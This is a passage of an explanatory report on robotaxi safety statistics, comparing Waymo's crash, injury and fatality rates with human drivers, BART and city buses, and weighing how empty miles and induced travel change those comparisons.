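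Teoh and colleagues also checked how they had classified the crashes against the federal records, which note whether police were involved. Police were involved in 68% of the crashes they considered reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. They conclude that their method is conservative, but these shares imply police involvement in about 180 of the 736 crashes, more than the 159 they counted. If the same shares held for Waymo's driverless vehicles, about 83 crashes would have involved police, and the reduction would be about 59%. Waymo would still be well ahead, though "police involvement" may be a looser condition than a filed report.

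The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but that figure is based on only two crashes in about half a million miles.

San Francisco is the important exception because it has the largest effect on Waymo's own figures. The table below gives human drivers' injury crashes per million vehicle-miles. The middle column removes Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes so that the two estimates are comparable.

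| City | Waymo's benchmark | Without the allowance | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The estimates agree closely for Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ by a factor of 3.6 for San Francisco. The institute's area includes Oakland and surrounding suburbs, while Waymo's benchmark represents the dense streets where its vehicles operate. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes in its benchmark. Using the institute's San Francisco rate, with the same adjustment for unreported crashes, would lower Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 71%. The true figure is probably between the two.

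The institute's 35% figure for San Francisco is probably too low for a separate reason. Injury crashes make up 53% of police-recorded crashes in that area, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that police in the San Francisco area record few minor collisions. This lowers the human crash total and makes Waymo look worse. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% below the human rate.

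Waymo supplied both the crash reports and the mileage for this study, so the institute checked the company's method more than its data. The study does not cover other companies. Cruise had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the same period, but outsiders could not calculate a crash rate without the company's mileage. The researchers consider their method unsustainable because three people cannot keep reading every crash report as fleets grow.

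### From vehicle-miles to passenger-miles

Unlike a private car, a robotaxi often drives with nobody in it. California requires robotaxi companies to report how far their vehicles travel while waiting for a request, while driving to a pickup, and with passengers aboard. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, added up Waymo's reports from August 2023 to December 2025. They cover 13.8 million trips, 19.3 million passengers and 86.3 million vehicle-miles. Passengers were aboard for 53.6% of those miles.

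The passenger share rose from 36% in the first month to between 55% and 57% by mid-2025, then levelled off. The average wait between trips fell to about 18 minutes by the end of 2025. Empty driving per trip fell from 5.1 miles to 2.8 as the fleet grew, since a larger fleet usually has a car closer to the next customer, but it is still close to the length of the average paid trip. Zipper told Streetsblog SF (2026) that people in the industry had assured him empty driving would fall to very low levels. Human ride-hail drivers run empty for over 40% of their miles, so robotaxis have not improved on them.

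Dividing passengers by trips gives 1.4 people per trip. If long trips carry about as many people as short ones, a Waymo vehicle provides:

0.536 × 1.4 ≈ 0.75 passenger-miles per vehicle-mile

A private car provides about 1.6, counting the driver. The rates for injury crashes per million passenger-miles are therefore:

Waymo: 0.67 / 0.75 ≈ 0.89

Human drivers: 3.77 / 1.6 ≈ 2.36

Waymo's advantage falls from 82% to 62%. For serious injuries and deaths it falls only from 95% to 89%, because the original gap was wider.

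The rate per vehicle-mile better describes the danger of a ride, because empty miles do not endanger a passenger who has yet to get in. Passenger-miles are the better measure for a city that wants to know how much harm a service does for each mile it carries a passenger.

Empty running also lowers the number of people hurt for reasons unrelated to good driving. Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer, gave Zipper a simple example. Suppose a taxi spends half its time with only the driver and half with the driver and a passenger, while a robotaxi on the same work spends half its time empty and half with one passenger:

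Taxi: ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5 people aboard on average

Robotaxi: ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5

If the two vehicles crashed equally often and equally hard, the robotaxi would harm a third as many occupants. With Abdelhalim's averages of 1.75 and 0.75 occupants, it would harm about 43% as many. Part of this reduction is a real benefit, because a robotaxi has no driver to injure. Empty trips also lower the average, but they don't make passengers any safer.

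Of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes, 31 involved an empty vehicle. These caused a known or possible injury 19% of the time, compared with 45% for crashes with passengers aboard. If the crashes with empty vehicles had caused injuries as often as the others, the institute's 81% reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74%, so empty vehicles explain only a small part of the reduction. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened, which supports this conclusion because airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car.

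Henry Liu, the Michigan engineer, suspects that people in the back of a robotaxi will buckle up less often than people in their own cars, which would make the same crash deadlier. Waymo requires seat belts, but at least one person was unbelted in 5 of the 33 occupied vehicles.

### Against BART and city buses

*Are Self-Driving Cars Safer than Public Transit?* makes the most direct comparison between a robotaxi and a train, though its author works in public transport and admits to being biased. The essay gives Waymo's rate of crashes with at least a moderate injury as 0.331 per million passenger-miles, and the rate of injuries and deaths on BART, San Francisco's regional metro, as 0.033, a tenth as high.

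The Waymo estimate is the company's rate for crashes with any injury multiplied by 30%, the share that caused a moderate or worse injury in the federal reports. It is converted to passenger-miles as above, with 1.34 people per trip and 40% empty running. The BART figure uses the system's reports to the federal government for 2014 to 2019, excluding suicides. The comparison treats the federal definition of a transit injury as the closest match to Waymo's moderate category.

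Newer data narrow the gap slightly. With Waymo's injury rate through June 2026 and Abdelhalim's occupancy:

0.67 × 0.30 / 0.75 ≈ 0.27 per million passenger-miles

This is eight times the BART figure, and two differences in counting make the gap look narrower than it is. Waymo's figure counts crashes, so a crash that hurts three people counts once, while BART's counts injured people. BART's figure also includes assaults and similar events, which cause most of its injuries and which a crash rate excludes. Leaving those events out would cut BART's rate by more than half and widen the gap to at least sixteenfold. A comparison of passengers' overall risk of injury during a trip should include them, but for both services.

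The BART figure is also low for an American railway. Based on National Academies data, subways, light rail and commuter trains together had about 7,600 injuries over some 32 billion passenger-miles in 2014, or 0.24 per million. That is seven times the essay's rate for BART and about the same as Waymo's moderate-injury rate. BART has no street running or level crossings, and its passengers travel unusually far per trip, both of which lower its rate per mile. These factors may not explain a sevenfold difference, and the essay's count could be missing some injuries. The tenfold gap applies to BART, not to American rail in general.

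The same calculation is possible for city buses. Transit agencies reported 16,228 bus injuries of all kinds in fiscal 2025, and passengers travel about 14 billion miles a year by bus.

| Service | What counts | Per million passenger-miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Crashes with any injury | 0.89 |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Crashes with a moderate or worse injury | 0.27 |
| BART, 2014–2019 | People hurt or killed, without suicides | 0.033 |
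| American passenger rail, 2014 | People hurt, without known suicides | 0.24 |
| City buses, fiscal 2025 | Everyone hurt | 1.2 |
| City buses, collisions only | Everyone hurt | 0.5 |

The collision figure for buses assumes that collisions caused 44% of injuries, as they did from 2018 to 2024. It is the fairest figure to compare with Waymo's, because Waymo's reports leave out passengers who fall when the car brakes but hits nothing. A robotaxi causes between half and nearly twice as much collision harm as a city bus, depending on whether the transit definition of an injury is closer to Waymo's moderate injuries or to all its injuries.

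This is a better result for robotaxis than transit advocates usually allow. A city bus is much more dangerous per vehicle-mile than a Waymo, and American buses carry too few people to fully make up the difference when risk is measured per passenger-mile. National figures, which include dial-a-ride vans, work out to an average of about five people aboard. A bus carrying 20 people on the same streets would be much safer per passenger-mile than a robotaxi. BART and full buses are safe by this measure partly because they carry many people, an advantage that a robotaxi with 1.4 passengers lacks.

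### How many miles it takes to count deaths

All of these comparisons concern injuries. For deaths, the record is still too short to say much.

When Zipper wrote in January 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven 127 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, calculated a rate of one fatal crash per 64 million miles, which looks worse than the American average of one death per 80 million.

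Chance alone could produce a much larger difference. If fatal crashes happen at random and two have occurred, the true average for that distance could, with 95% confidence, be anything from 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing by 127 million miles gives:

0.2 to 5.7 fatal crashes per 100 million vehicle-miles

This range includes a vehicle six times safer than the average American driver and one more than four times as dangerous.

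Raifman also compares the number of fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles with a national rate that counts each death once. One of Waymo's two crashes was a seven-car collision in San Francisco, and the other was in Tempe, Arizona. Teoh and colleagues provide a matching rate because they count every vehicle in a fatal crash. Human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in 2.8 fatal crashes over 127 million miles, slightly more than Waymo's two.

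Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, but its newer figures limit what the count can be. Fatal crashes fall under "serious injury or worse", and there were three of those through June 2026, two in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area. If the crashes that Zipper mentioned are among them, as the places suggest, Waymo had two or three fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles:

Two crashes: 0.7 per 100 million miles, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 2.7

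Three crashes: 1.1 per 100 million miles, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 3.2

Ordinary drivers would have had about six crashes in this category. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time, so the evidence favors Waymo but is not conclusive. Waymo's count could also be incomplete, because the company leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. The human rate includes crashes on faster roads than the ones Waymo uses, which probably makes it too high for this comparison.

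Serious injuries and deaths together have fallen by 95%, but the same three crashes are a reason not to assume that deaths alone have fallen as much. Only about a tenth of human drivers' crashes in this category are fatal, while at least two of Waymo's three apparently were. That may be chance, but it is also what one would expect if careful software avoids most bad crashes and can do little when somebody else is driving very fast. Waymo reasonably counts deaths together with serious injuries, because counting serious injuries alone would make a vehicle that killed people outright look safe. However, the combined rate cannot be used as a death rate.

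A single crash can change these numbers. On November 16, 2026, a speeding car hit one of two Waymo vehicles stopped at an intersection in Phoenix and pushed it into the other. Three people went to the hospital, one with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. If that person were to die, Waymo's record would gain two fatal involvements from one death when involvements are counted by vehicle.

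In 2016, RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how much driving such a test needs. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human average of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has now driven nearly that far, but its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. With two deaths, the requirement rises to about 580 million miles, and with three, to about 710 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, which would allow a comparison with other services, requires data on about 96 deaths. A fleet with the average human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, and a safer fleet would need more.

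A passenger's own risk takes longer still to establish, because most people who die in crashes with a robotaxi will be outside it. With no passenger deaths at all, a company needs about three divided by the target rate:

Goodall's rate for car occupants: 3 / (0.28 per 100 million) ≈ 1.1 billion passenger-miles

His rate for bus occupants: 3 / (0.015 per 100 million) ≈ 20 billion passenger-miles

Waymo's 271.3 million vehicle-miles amount to about 200 million passenger-miles. At 50 million vehicle-miles a quarter and with no passenger deaths, the fleet would match the car rate after about six more years and the bus rate after about 130, or around 20 using the USAFacts rate for city buses, 0.09. Growth in mileage will shorten all of these periods, but a single passenger death would lengthen each by more than half.

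Developers therefore look for indirect evidence. Waymo's engineers simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with their software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the idea that robotaxis prevent deaths, but the company chose and ran the test, and a simulation cannot include failures that its designers did not think of. The airbag record of Waymo's vehicles is probably the best available guide to a passenger's risk. Applying its 95% reduction to the USAFacts rate of 0.53 deaths for car occupants would give about 0.03 per 100 million passenger-miles, which is better than a city bus, but nobody can yet show that deaths have fallen in proportion.

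### What robotaxis do to total travel

Koopman, like Litman, prefers deaths per resident because a rate per mile leaves out any change in how much people drive. Litman compares four American cities where transit use grew strongly (Denver, Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle) with four where it did not (Cleveland, Dallas, Houston and Milwaukee). From 1990 to 2010, the traffic death rate per resident fell much further in the first group. Eight cities are too few to separate the effect of transit from everything else that changed in them, but the comparison illustrates the kind of change that a rate per mile leaves out.

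Zipper expects robotaxis to add traffic because they are pleasant to use. If they become cheap, people will take more and longer trips, and some of those trips will replace train and bus rides. Teoh and colleagues agree that added traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit they measured.

Waymo replies that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause more crashes than it prevents. That threshold is too low, because the extra miles would have the robotaxis' lower crash rate too. If every car in a city crashed at 18% of the human rate, driving would have to grow more than fivefold before injury crashes returned to their old level. At the institute's more cautious 32%, it would have to triple. Zipper's example of a 4% rise in crashes assumed vehicles only 20% safer than people, and the measured gap is now much wider.

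Waymo also cites studies in which shared automated vehicles reduce traffic. Those benefits depend largely on strangers sharing rides, and the average of 1.4 passengers per trip has hardly changed since the service began.

The more important question is what passengers would have done otherwise. In California, the average Waymo trip consisted of about 3.4 miles with passengers and 2.9 without, or 6.3 vehicle-miles in all. A private car making the same journey would have driven about 3.4. The service therefore reduces crashes only if enough of its trips replace car trips. Ignoring the danger of the other ways to travel, the necessary share is:

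(6.3 / 3.4) × (robotaxi crash rate / human crash rate)

Robotaxis probably reduce injury crashes if at least about 33% of their passengers would otherwise have gone by car, based on Waymo's figures. The share needed to reduce all police-reportable crashes is about 59%, based on the institute's figures. For fatal crashes, two or three against an expected six gives a share of roughly 60% to 95%, so nearly all passengers might have to come from cars before the service reduced deaths. Trips that replace walking or cycling make these thresholds somewhat easier to meet, since pedestrians and cyclists face a good deal of risk themselves. Trips that replace a bus ride hardly help, because the bus runs anyway.

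Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of robotaxi passengers how they would otherwise have traveled. The nearest evidence comes from ride-hailing receipts analyzed by YipitData, a market research company. It compared 268 Uber customers in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area who began using Waymo in late 2025 with Uber customers who never did. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the new Waymo users cut their Uber trips by 13.8%, while the others cut theirs by 13.2%. The Waymo users' total ride-hailing trips rose by 11%, so most of their robotaxi rides seem to have been in addition to their usual Uber trips. Those rides could have replaced driving, taking a bus or walking, or they could have been trips the passengers would not otherwise have made. The new Waymo users were also unusually heavy Uber customers before they began using Waymo.

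Older evidence about ride-hailing is mixed. *Just a better taxi?*, a 2014 survey of 380 ride-hailing users in San Francisco, found that at least half of their trips replaced something other than a taxi, including transit and driving. Mass Transit, citing the city's transport authority, reports that Uber and Lyft later caused an estimated two-thirds of an increase in San Francisco's traffic, after promising to reduce it.

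The reply that robotaxis mostly replace cars is more convincing in some places than others. In a Los Angeles survey reported by LAist, 91% of respondents traveled by private vehicle, and the next most common category, walking and scooters, reached only 30%, so most robotaxi trips there would presumably otherwise have been car trips. San Francisco has far more transit use that robotaxis could replace. Waymo (2024) said that 36% of its riders there had used the service to connect to trains and buses, but that figure includes people who did so only once, so it is little help in estimating how often a robotaxi replaced the train or bus part of the trip as well.

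The BART essay estimates that BART prevented about 900 moderate injuries within San Francisco in 2019 and Waymo about 25 in 2024, assuming all their passengers would otherwise have driven. The choice of 2019 favors BART, which lost more than half of its riders in the pandemic. But a service that carries so many people can prevent more injuries than a fleet of safe cars, and a robotaxi company that took a noticeable number of its riders would have to make up for the lost safety benefit.

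New York is a useful test because robotaxis there would compete with both taxis and subways. Streetsblog SF (2026) described a report estimating that 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 vehicle-miles a day if taxi trips do not fall. According to the report, robotaxis would more likely replace Uber and Lyft cars gradually, but traffic would still grow because robotaxis run empty 14.8% more than human-driven ride-hail cars. In California, robotaxis spend about 58% of their empty time parked, and New York has few places to park.

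At the crash rates in Waymo's current cities, 2,000 robotaxis that didn't replace any other vehicles would cause about 70 injury crashes a year. If they replaced human ride-hail drivers, they would prevent nearly 300 a year, even though they would drive about 11% farther than those drivers had.
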